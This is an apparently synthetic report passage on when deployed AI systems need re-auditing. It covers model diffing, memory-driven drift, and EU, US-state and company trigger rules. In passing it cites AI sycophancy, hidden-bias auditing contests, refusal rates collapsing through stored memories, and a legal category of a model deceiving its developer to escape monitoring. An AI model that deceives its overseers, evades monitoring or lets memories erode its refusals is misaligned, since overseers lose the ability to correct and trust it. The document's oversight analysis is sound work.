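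Gupte and colleagues provide the closest test of continual change. The original autoencoder became steadily less accurate over the five generations, relative to the control. Retraining it for each generation largely restored the reconstruction, but in the smaller model, useful information remained spread over more features than before. This can happen in their simplified mathematical version, where the columns of a matrix W hold the feature directions and retraining rotates them by Q. The reconstruction depends only on WWᵀ, which the rotation doesn't change, because (WQ)(WQ)ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ. But a 45-degree rotation would change how a concept registers on two features from (1, 0) to about (0.71, 0.71). An auditor reading only the first feature would see a weaker signal, although the model had lost nothing. A good reconstruction score is therefore not enough to show that an old audit tool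 still works.

### Comparing a model's internals before and after

Model diffing compares the internal activity of two versions of a model to find what an update changed. One method trains a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns a single set of features for both versions. Each feature has one vector for the old model and one for the new. If the old model's vector is close to zero, the concept that the feature represents may be new.

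This could be an inexpensive first stage of a triggered audit. The auditor would list the features that changed most, then test for the behaviour those features suggest. This might reveal changes that the standard tests don't cover, such as the sycophancy that OpenAI's launch tests left out in April 2025. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) similarly recommends diffing as a first step towards finding unknown changes, followed by rigorous testing.

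*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested a new method for finding the relevant change in ten models altered by narrow fine-tuning. The method succeeded on all ten, while three versions of earlier methods succeeded on six, five and four. But these were probably easy cases, because narrowly fine-tuned models are unrealistically easy to detect, according to an argument by Minder and colleagues cited in *Diff Mining* (2026). An ordinary product update changes many things at once, most of them harmless. *Diff Mining* also describes auditing contests in which teams searched for 52 hidden biases, and some teams failed after tens of hours of work.

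Diffing can raise false alarms too. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) identifies two ways a crosscoder can make an old concept look new. Training the crosscoder to use few features can push the old model's direction for a concept to zero even though that model uses the concept. The crosscoder can also assign a concept to the new model alone when the old model represents it through a different combination of features.

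Finding a suspicious feature is therefore a good reason to run more tests, but auditors have little reason to skip tests when they find none. Diffing also requires access to the internals of both versions. The employer with the hiring assistant doesn't have that access, so only the provider, or an auditor working with the provider, could do the diffing.

### What an audit of the weights leaves out

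Examining the weights alone cannot establish how a system will behave with memories it has not yet stored. Al-Tawaha and colleagues write the agent's response y as a draw from π(y | x, r), where π is the model, x is the request and r is the text retrieved from memory. An audit of the weights examines π, but the response also depends on r, which is empty or artificial during most tests and keeps growing afterwards. When the coding agent's refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, its weights had not changed, so comparing them would not have revealed the drop.

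A probe that runs while the system is in use has an advantage because text retrieved from memory affects the activations it reads. But memory also makes prompts longer and less like those the auditor used to check the probe. In Bakker and Louizos's tests, the scores of standard probes for correct maths answers fell from 0.78 to 0.63 on a different set of maths problems, even though the models stayed the same.

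Another option is to inspect the retrieved text directly. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that compares each request with the memories retrieved for it and predicts violations before the agent responds. It caught 97% of violations in the medical scenario and 98% in the university one. Judging from its other scores, roughly half of its warnings were false alarms, so it would be better suited to routine filtering than to deciding when to call in an auditor.

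### What can replace an obvious trigger

One substitute is to re-audit after a set amount of accumulated change. The employer could count the comments stored in memory, and the developer could track continual learning by counting training steps or measuring how much the model's internal activity has changed. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) measures that change by running the same 115 neutral prompts at every saved stage of training, which takes little computing.

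The choice of measure affects which changes an audit can detect. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) passes every stage through one fixed autoencoder and calculates the change in each feature's average activity. If a feature rises by one unit on half of the prompts and falls by one on the rest, its average stays the same. *From Weights to Features* (2026) instead averages the size of the changes, ignoring their direction, so the same example gives a value of one. The second measure is safer for an audit because opposite changes don't cancel out.

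Neither quantity directly measures harm. Tsatsos found that the size of the rotation did not predict how much accuracy a probe lost. A limit on accumulated change would suit the slow decline seen in self-training, but the service agent went wrong after a single refund and a high rating, which would add little to a count of stored memories.

Testing with realistic memory contents addresses the danger more directly. The auditor could copy the hiring assistant's stored comments, freeze them, and run the paired applications with and without them. Some pairs should now differ in career gaps as well as names. The auditor could also test possible future comments by adding invented ones, for instance 50 that mark down applicants with gaps, to see how many it takes to shift the scores. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends testing for planted memories, leaks of private information,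 outdated entries, and hostile influence that persists across sessions. Such tests can't cover every comment a recruiter might write, but they show how easily the memory can distort the system's behavior.

Resetting the memory returns the system to a state that the auditor examined. If a fault exists only in the memory and arises at a random time, a monthly reset removes it after about two weeks on average. At the cost model's $400,000 a year, the fault would cost roughly $17,000, compared with $200,000 under yearly audits. A reset also erases everything useful that the system had learned. Restoring a tested copy instead of an empty memory keeps some of that. Letting old entries expire is a milder form of reset, consistent with the flat results for the design that favoured recent memories. According to *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (2025), few agents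 let memories expire or check them on retrieval. The survey also warns that a bad memory can spread to other agents through shared storage, where resetting one agent would not remove it. Tools that the system made for itself need resetting as well. For continual learning, the equivalent is restoring the audited weights, which gives up all the training since then.

Audits on fixed dates catch gradual decline without anyone having to measure change, but memory doesn't grow at the same speed everywhere. If recruiters in one office add 50 comments a month and those in another add five, a yearly audit allows 600 new comments in the first office and 60 in the second. A scheduled audit also comes too late for a sudden collapse, such as the service agent's, unless automated tests run between audits. At each scheduled audit, a second run with the memory switched off would show whether a difference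 from last year comes from the memory or from something else, such as a new model.

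## Do current laws and company policies use triggers, schedules or both?

Most current rules use both triggers and schedules, but usually for different things. A company typically has to assess a model when it releases a new or substantially changed version, and review its written policies or internal procedures on a fixed schedule. Few rules require anyone to retest an unchanged product, and under most rules the company that makes a change also decides whether it is substantial enough to require a new assessment.

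The EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including those that select job applicants. The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) helps companies comply with the Act's rules for general-purpose models. In the US, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York City's Local Law 144 covers hiring tools, and Colorado has just replaced a broad AI law with a narrower one. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix H* is part of a voluntary framework for agencies that buy AI systems. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written policies on the catastrophic risks of their own models.

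| Rule | What sets off a new assessment | Longest interval | Who assesses | Who decides that a trigger has occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for hiring systems | Substantial modification | None | Provider | Provider |
| EU Code of Practice | Material change in the model, its use or the evidence; serious incident | Six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Developer, usually with outside evaluators | Developer |
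| California SB 53 | Release of a new or substantially modified model | None for the model; one year for the company's framework | Developer | Developer |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | Developer | Developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | One year for an audit of compliance | Developer for the model; independent auditor for compliance | Developer |
| New York City Local Law 144 | None | One year | Independent auditor | No trigger |
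| Colorado, 2024 law (repealed) | Intentional and substantial modification | One year | Company using the system, or its contractor | Company using the system |
| Colorado, 2026 law | None; material updates require only a notice | None | Nobody | Developer, for the notice |
| Council on Criminal Justice | Any of five kinds of event | One year for substantial-risk systems | Vendor | Not specified |
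| Anthropic, February 2026 | Release of a significantly more capable model | Six months | Anthropic, with outside review in some cases | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | New frontier model, or a significant change in capability or deployment | None | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | New frontier model, or a later version with meaningful new capabilities | None fixed | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind |

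### Substantial modification in the EU

Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a substantial modification. A conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, data and human oversight. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

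The employer that built the hiring assistant would be its provider under the Act. If a manager started using the assistant to rank staff for promotion, the intended purpose would change and the employer would need a new assessment. It is less clear whether the new model in March would require one. If the employer's initial assessment had planned for new models and set tests that each one must pass, the employer could argue that the change was foreseen. That argument would be weak if the assessment said only that the model may change.

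Article 43(4) also exempts some changes to systems that continue to learn after launch. A change is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. This exemption resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plan, but the FDA authorises each plan before the maker can use it. Providers of hiring systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so no outside body has to approve the list of exempt changes.

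The Act does set time limits for systems that an outside body certifies, such as some biometric systems and AI in regulated products. Their certificates last at most four or five years, and the certifier periodically audits the provider's quality management. A hiring system has no such certificate. Its provider has to monitor it in use but doesn't have to repeat the conformity assessment on a fixed schedule.

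Many changes that affect users can fall short of a substantial modification. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) lists examples that include retraining, recalibration, changes to software dependencies and shifts in performance for subgroups. After such an update, a doctor may still rely on a diagnostic system in the way that suited the old version. Ferrario and Hatherley propose telling users about a permitted change only when it passes a set threshold, because notices about every update would overload them.

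There is little practice to learn from yet. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) mentions the May 2026 political agreement to delay the EU Act. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amending law took effect on 27 July and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

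### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

A company that fine-tunes another company's general-purpose model may take on legal duties of its own. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, the company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the company can't find out how much computing that was, and the original is powerful enough to count as posing systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

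The small training runs that made models misaligned in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments fall far below this threshold. If each of their 5,400 examples has 500 tokens and the model has 70 billion weights, one pass through the examples takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. That is around one three-millionth of the threshold. The Commission's rule determines which company has the duties of a provider, and it exempts thousands of small modifiers from those duties. It does not determine whether a model needs testing again.

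The Code of Practice has much broader triggers. A company that signs it writes a Model Report, which explains why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable. The company has to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that justification. The examples in the Code include:

- a material change in the model's capabilities or behaviour, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing per answer;
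- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems;
- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one;
- better evaluation methods, or other evidence that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.

Unlike most of the laws in the table, the Code therefore covers audits that become outdated even though the model hasn't changed. If a company makes a deliberate change that requires an update, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Other updates are due within a reasonable time after the company learns of the reason for them.

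The Code also sets a schedule, under which the company must give the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. It can skip this update if the model's capabilities, behaviour and tools haven't changed since the last report, or if it will release a more capable model within a month. The exception for unchanged models saves work, but it makes the schedule less useful for catching overlooked changes, because a company that has missed a change will also believe it can skip the update.

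Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the company has searched and found nobody suitable. This makes the Code the closest of these rules to a combined policy for testing frontier models. Its main weakness is that each company is the first to judge how the word "materially" applies to its own model.

### The three state laws on frontier models

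California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A large developer, with revenue above $500 million a year, must also include a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and state to what extent outside evaluators took part, though it does not have to use any.

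The law doesn't define "substantially modified". It requires each large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that explains how the developer decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. One developer could therefore base its test on measured capabilities, and another on the amount of extra training. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, which gives the company a reason to define the term loosely.

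The definition of a frontier model requires the developer to count the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run. A model trained with 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations would therefore come under the law after another 0.2 × 10²⁶ operations of reinforcement learning. But this total only determines which models the law covers. The developer still decides which later changes to a covered model are substantial.

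The trigger may not cover changes outside the model, because it refers to a modified version of the *model*. In July 2025, xAI's software added old instructions to Grok's input but did not change the underlying model, so on a natural reading this would not have required a transparency report. The laws also concern only catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

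SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. They must also send the state's emergency office a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they give the office in writing. This reporting duty doesn't set how often developers must make the assessments.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives the RAISE Act almost the same triggers and intervals, but the state office must agree to any schedule other than every three months. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that enforcement starts in January 2027.

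According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027 and copies much of the California law. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a law firm briefing by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), identifies its main addition as a yearly audit by an independent third party.

### Auditing the company or auditing the model

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to retain an independent auditor every year from 2028. The audit examines the company's procedures, and the auditor may never test a model. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describes any material departures from it and assesses the developer's internal controls. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

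The Illinois statute requires the auditor to have experience with experts in frontier-model safety and to receive all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but it doesn't require the auditor to run any evaluations. Some summaries give a different impression. For example, one on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' briefings, describes the requirement as an audit of "model risks and mitigations".

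Suppose a developer's framework defines a substantial modification as a new training run that uses at least a tenth of the computing power used to train the original model. In March, the developer fine-tunes its model with far less than that, and the model becomes more willing to help with cyberattacks. The developer publishes no new report because its definition doesn't require one. The following January, the auditor checks whether the developer applied its definition correctly and finds that it did, so the developer passes the audit even though nobody has tested the new version for this danger.

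The audit would work better if the developer had broken its own rules. If the developer had promised in its framework to run an evaluation after any fine-tuning, the auditor could compare the logs of training runs and evaluations to find any fine-tuning that wasn't followed by one. An audit of procedures can also examine every change made during the year, while a test of the model covers only the version running on the day of the test. But, as with the FDA's inspections, a complete log shows only that the tests took place.

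In September 2026, California passed SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate who may audit AI systems. According to a second briefing on Mondaq, these laws similarly cover audits of the internal controls and processes that a company needs to comply with state law. The audits remain voluntary. If somebody sues the company over harm from its model, a court may treat an audit as relevant, but it won't settle the case.

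*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and it gives public bodies powers to verify their claims. The report concludes that California still needs to strengthen the organisations that carry out evaluations. Until it does, the state will depend heavily on the companies' own results.

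### Colorado's repealed combined policy

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) came close to the combined policy in the cost model. It required a company using a high-risk AI system to complete an impact assessment at least once a year and within 90 days after any "intentional and substantial modification" became available. Such a modification was a deliberate change that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination. The company could do the assessment itself or hire a contractor, so the law didn't guarantee an independent audit.

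The 90-day limit let a company keep a harmful change in use while assessing it. At the cost model's rate of $400,000 a year, 90 days of harm would cost about $99,000, twice the price of an audit. The law also exempted changes from a system's learning after launch if the company had determined them in its first assessment and documented them. Only deliberate modifications triggered a new assessment, but the yearly assessment could have found the effects of accidental ones.

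Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement for Colorado's AI Act on 14 May 2026. It will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Goodwin reports that the new law drops the impact assessments. It keeps a trigger, but only for sending a notice.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires developers of decision-making systems to tell the companies that use them about material updates within a reasonable time. These include new versions, changed model parameters and changed default settings, if the developer knows or should know that they are likely to materially affect the system's results when it is used as intended. Bug fixes without such effects are exempt. Developers must also keep version identifiers and changelogs for at least three years, which would help a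 later auditor establish what changed and when.

Such notices could provide the information that event-triggered policies often lack, but they may not help the employer with the hiring assistant. The duty to report new versions applies to technology that a developer markets, configures or contracts for use in important decisions about people. A provider that sells a general-purpose model, and doesn't know that the employer has built it into a hiring system, probably has no such duty. An employer that bought a finished hiring product would receive the notice.

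The Council on Criminal Justice keeps both parts of a combined policy in a single page. Systems with substantial risk need reassessment every year, and the vendor should return at once for a full assessment if any of these happens:

- an update changes the system's core functions, learning process or decision logic;
- an agency applies the system to new uses or new groups of people;
- there is evidence of errors, unexpected behaviour or declining performance;
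- someone identifies bias or a constitutional problem;
- relevant laws, policies or human rights conditions change.

Only the first trigger requires a change to the software. For a policing tool, the second would apply if the tool moved to a district with a different population, which a version number would not show. But the vendor assesses its own product, and frequent full assessments could cost more than they save, as in the hiring example. The Council advises agencies to negotiate these duties in their contracts because the framework is not binding.

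### How the companies' own triggers changed

Early company frameworks measured "effective compute", which is the amount of computing used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Training a model with the same amount of computing but a method twice as efficient would double its effective compute.

| Framework | Evaluate again after this increase in effective compute | Or after this time |
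|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4 times | Three months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than 2 times, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | No interval |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 times | Three months of fine-tuning progress |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4 times | Six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements |

A hundredfold increase in effective compute would have triggered a new evaluation six times under OpenAI's policy, three times under Anthropic's and twice under Google DeepMind's. The time limits covered improvements that use little computing, such as better tools or prompting methods. Without those limits, a model could have gained abilities for a year without triggering a new evaluation.

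Later versions rely more on judgement. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 applies to new frontier models, agents that substantially advance what AI can do, and significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as releasing its weights. It also covers smaller updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability. The framework tracks biological and chemical, cyber and self-improvement capabilities, so that month's sycophantic GPT-4o update would have fit any of these triggers poorly.

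Under Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, the company assesses risk when it first releases a new frontier model, and again if a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. It also runs early-warning tests, with alert levels set low enough to leave a safety margin before the next round of tests. A company that tests less often needs a wider margin, so the alert levels depend on how often it tests.

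Anthropic, by contrast, moved towards a schedule in February 2026. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy centres on Risk Reports, which cover its models together and are published every three to six months. The policy also requires a new discussion of risk when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model. Of the three companies, Anthropic now has the clearest schedule, although it writes the reports itself and only some of them need outside review.

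Precise rules are easier for outsiders to check. When Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, it disclosed that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late. Nobody could have identified a three-day breach if the rule had only required testing "when appropriate". A fixed deadline doesn't make the tests themselves any better, however.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found this kind of discretion throughout the industry in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions such as pausing development. The team works at SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, and scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%, and seven frameworks scored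 zero on internal audit.

They also found that some commitments had become weaker in later versions without a clear justification. A company that can rewrite its triggers can avoid a re-audit without breaking any promise. The three state laws partly address this by requiring large developers to publish each material change to their frameworks, with reasons, within 30 days. The scores measure only what the companies wrote down, and a company with a vague policy might still test its models often. Several of the companies have since revised their frameworks. Mondaq reports that OpenAI released a separate Frontier Governance Framework in 2026, designed to fit the three states' laws.

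### A re-assessment after an incident

In July 2026, OpenAI described how it had paused a long-horizon model, one that works on a single task for a long time, and later restored it. An incident, rather than a release or a scheduled date, prompted the re-assessment. Short tests before launch can easily miss behaviour that appears only after hours of work, so incidents are an especially useful trigger for re-assessing such models.

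Few of the legal triggers apply when a developer pauses a model and then restores the same version, because the developer has neither released a new model nor substantially modified an old one. If only its own staff use the model, the developer hasn't "deployed" it under the state laws either, since they count only access by third parties. The EU Code does list serious incidents and near misses as possible grounds for updating a Model Report.

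The state laws require developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. An incident that causes no death, injury or catastrophic harm counts only if the model, outside a test, deceived its developer to escape controls or monitoring in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Reporting an incident doesn't oblige the developer to evaluate the model again before restoring it, unless the developer's own framework says so.

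### What happened when a city required yearly audits

New York City has required AI audits the longest. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, or how often it gives them an above-median score, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio. The employer must publish a summary, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

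The rule requires audits only on a schedule, so the hiring assistant's January audit would still count after the model changed in March. Auditors also normally use historical data, which can mix several versions of a tool. Suppose the impact ratio for women was 0.9 for ten months, then fell to 0.6 after an update two months before the audit. With equal numbers of applicants each month and a constant rate for men, the ratio for the year would be 0.85. US regulators traditionally suspect discrimination when the ratio is below 0.8, so the yearly figure would pass that test although the current version would fail it. Reporting results separately for each version would show the fall.

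Employers also have wide discretion over whether the law applies to them. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives that output more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters read the assistant's scores and then choose whom to interview could decide that it doesn't need an audit.

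In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for applicants. The other employers may have broken the law, but some may not have used a covered tool and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Outsiders couldn't tell these cases apart, so the researchers called the result "null compliance".

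The city's own enforcement also found few violations. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) reports that the responsible city department received only two complaints about these tools in two years. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints, but rejected applicants rarely know that software scored them or whether an auditor examined it in the past year.

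## Which changes should trigger a re-audit, and what should the schedule add?

Few changes justify a full re-audit. After most changes, the company running the system can repeat a fixed set of tests and call in an auditor only if the results get worse. A full re-audit makes sense when people use the system for a new purpose, or when something has gone seriously wrong and nobody knows why. Scheduled audits should cover what the fixed tests leave out and check whether the triggers for re-auditing work. The evidence on how AI systems change supports this division, but nobody has measured how well it works in practice.

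### Three ways to define a trigger

A rule can name the part that changed, a measured change in behaviour, or an event outside the system.

Triggers based on changes to a system's parts are the easiest to apply. For example, an employer that edits the hiring assistant's prompt can test the edit before release. But most edits do no harm, so requiring an audit after each one would mostly produce false alarms. The rule would also miss unknown or unintended changes, such as the old instructions that were accidentally included in Grok's input in July 2025.

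A trigger based on behaviour works whatever caused the change. Suppose the employer sends the assistant the same 200 pairs of applications every week, with names in each pair that suggest different origins. The audit's limit was an average gap of 0.25 points between the two applications in a pair, so the employer treats any larger average gap as an alarm. If the gap in one pair varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the average over 200 pairs has a standard error of 1.2/√200, or about 0.085 points. An assistant with no bias would still set off a false alarm in about 15% of years. An update that created a true gap of 0.4 points would set off the alarm in the first week 96% of the time.

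The same test would miss a penalty for career gaps and most faults that affect one application in a thousand. Broader measures of drift cover more kinds of change, but they also flag harmless ones, such as a move to different hardware.

Outside events, such as incidents, newly published attacks and new uses, can make an audit out of date even when the system stays the same. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from cybercrime. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that humans were still closely directing attacks that used its model. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the work. Auditors who had made their annual plan that summer would have had good reason to revise it.

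False alarms occur here when a published attack doesn't work on the system or a complaint turns out to be unfounded. Misses are harder to count because someone has to notice and report an incident, and a manager who finds a new use for the assistant may not tell anyone.

### What the main proposals require

Abraham and Bucknall would require disclosure when a provider edits a component, updated documentation when behaviour drifts, and a full re-evaluation only after a large shift in abilities or refusals. Such a shift could also reopen the question of which company counts as the model's provider under the EU AI Act.

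The disclosures would be useful even when no audit follows, because a later auditor could see what had changed and when. But the scheme has no step between updating a document and re-evaluating the whole model, and no trigger for incidents, new attacks or new uses. Abraham and Bucknall also leave open which behaviours to measure and where to set the thresholds. Their proposal fits hosted models best, because anyone can modify a model with public weights and the original developer may never find out.

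Brundage and colleagues propose certificates that lapse pending review after a material change. Auditors would need continuous access to notice such changes in time, so this automatic downgrading belongs to what the paper calls high assurance. In January 2026, the paper suggested that high assurance might become possible in early 2027 if large investments began soon. Under moderate assurance, its near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors at least verify that the system they examine is the one in use.

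They estimate, very roughly, that a moderate-assurance audit would cost $1 million or more, far above the $50,000 assumed for the hiring assistant. An unnecessary re-audit would therefore be expensive, and they warn auditors against overreacting to change.

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, links changes to particular conclusions more closely than the other proposals do. Each piece of evidence has a record of the configuration that produced it, a review date and a list of the components it depends on. When a component changes, the response depends on the size of the change and on how strongly the evidence depends on that component:

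| Dependence on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Evidence no longer valid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

A review here means that a person confirms the evidence still holds. In a hypothetical example, a customer service agent can pay refunds, and a separate check on the server blocks any above a limit. A major model change invalidates the evidence that the check works. It also calls for a retest of the safeguard on customers' data, but doesn't affect the results of a drill that measures how fast staff detect a problem. A patch to the prompt affects none of this evidence.

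That last result is questionable, because the length of an edit doesn't reliably predict its effect. Nearly everything a language model does depends on its weights and prompt, so accurate records would often list both as critical, and even a patch would then require at least a review.

Srivastava separates four activities that proposals for "continuous" assurance often run together:

- Calendar reviews establish whether evidence and permissions to operate are still current.
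- Continuous monitoring shows whether a signal has crossed a set threshold, but not whether safeguards work.
- Scheduled challenges, such as drills and forced failures, show whether safeguards and monitors still work.
- Event-triggered reassessment shows whether particular evidence still holds after a change or an incident.

For the most serious risks, the suggested defaults are daily automated checks, weekly human review, monthly retests of safeguards and a new authorisation at least every 90 days. For the least serious, the automated checks are monthly and everything else is yearly. These intervals are illustrative too. Nobody has tested any of the framework's seven hypotheses, including the claim that ranking risks by consequence avoids more harm than spreading effort evenly.

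Gomez and colleagues compare how often a developer's internal auditors could return:

| Cycle | Best suited to | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | Governance and stable technical controls | Findings about models may be out of date months before the next audit |
| Half-yearly or quarterly | Models and fast-changing controls, especially after an incident | Heavy demands on the teams under audit |
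| Ad hoc, lasting six to eight weeks | Unexpected problems outside the plan | Limited assurance, and less time for planned audits |
| Continuous and automated | Logs, access controls and other technical signals | High initial cost, and somebody has to check the automated tools |

They draw on professional standards and practice in other industries, not on measured results from AI companies. The availability of auditors limits how often audits can happen, and so does staff time, because the same engineering and safety teams must give interviews, provide documents and do follow-up work for every audit. Too many audits produce "assurance fatigue", a term they take from earlier work.

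A review that takes six to eight weeks is too slow to be the first response to a fault in a system already in use. OpenAI edited ChatGPT's system prompt within hours of recognising the model's sycophancy problem in April 2025. Requiring an audit before every prompt edit would have delayed that repair. Operators should therefore be free to undo a change or make an urgent repair at once, provided they test the result afterwards.

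### Matching the response to the change

An operator can log a change, run a fixed test set, have an auditor re-examine the affected claims, or commission a full re-audit. The fixed test set is a collection of inputs that the operator runs itself, comparing each result with the audited version's result. These are reasonable starting points for a system like the hiring assistant:

| Change | Response | Reason |
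|---|---|---|
| New layout for the recruiters' screen | Log it | The model's input and scores stay the same, but an investigator may later need the date |
| Ordinary code around the model | Run the tests that use this code | Engineers can usually trace which tests such an edit could affect |
| System prompt, however small the edit | Run the whole fixed test set before release | The prompt accompanies every application, and minor wording can have large effects |
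| Filter, quantization or serving equipment | Run the fixed test set and count missing answers | Effects vary between models, and an unchanged average can hide opposite changes |
| Unexplained alarm from monitoring | Run the fixed test set | The alarm shows a difference, but not whether it matters |
| Stored memory passes a set size | Run the fixed test set with and without a copy of the memory | Behaviour can change gradually, with no release to test |
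| New tool or source of documents | Re-audit the affected claims | The system can do or read things that the old tests didn't cover |
| New attack or new legal criterion | Re-audit the affected claims | Only some conclusions depend on it, and old results may be enough to apply a new criterion |
| Further training or a new model version | Re-audit every claim about the model's answers | Even brief training can alter behaviour unrelated to its subject |
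| New use or new group of people | Re-audit in full before it starts | The earlier conclusions never covered it |
| Serious incident with no known cause | Re-audit in full | Nobody knows which claims it affects |
| Accumulated changes pass a set limit | Re-audit in full | Small changes can add up or interact |

If a test result falls outside the audited margin, the operator should next have an auditor re-examine the affected claims. Someone must also decide whether the system stays in use in the meantime. Owotogbe and colleagues want the rules to specify in advance who makes this decision, who investigates and who must be told about the problem. Nobody has yet tested their requirements in real audits.

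The table's requirement for further training is the most expensive, and the evidence for it comes largely from experiments with deliberately bad training data. If audits of successive ordinary updates kept finding no problems, it would be reasonable to require only the fixed test set for such updates.

The need for a re-audit depends on the stakes as well as the kind of change. A new filter on an agent that can move money deserves more scrutiny than the same filter on an assistant that drafts emails. Srivastava would rank systems by the harm they could do if their safeguards failed, so that a company can't use the existence of a safeguard as a reason to test it less often.

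### What the schedule should add

A scheduled audit that only repeats the fixed test set adds little, because the operator has already run those tests many times. The auditor should spend the time on new tests and on changes that did not trigger a re-audit. For the hiring assistant, the auditor would read a sample of the recruiters' comments and build paired applications around whatever the recruiters criticise.

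Auditors also need to talk to people. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are no more useful to them than none. A recruiter may casually mention a use of the assistant that an auditor would struggle to find in the logs.

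The auditor can check the trigger list by examining a random sample of changes that set off no trigger. If all n sampled changes are harmless, the share of harmful changes among those that set off no trigger is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n) with 95% confidence. Srivastava uses this standard formula for safety tests and notes that 29 clean results put the share below 10%. One employer may not make that many changes in a year, so auditors would probably have to pool results from several customers.

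After a partial re-audit, only the claims that the auditor examined should get a new expiry date. If the auditor re-examines the hiring assistant's resistance to hidden instructions in October, the conclusion about names should still expire the following January. Srivastava applies a similar rule to permission to operate, which can't outlast any of the evidence it depends on.

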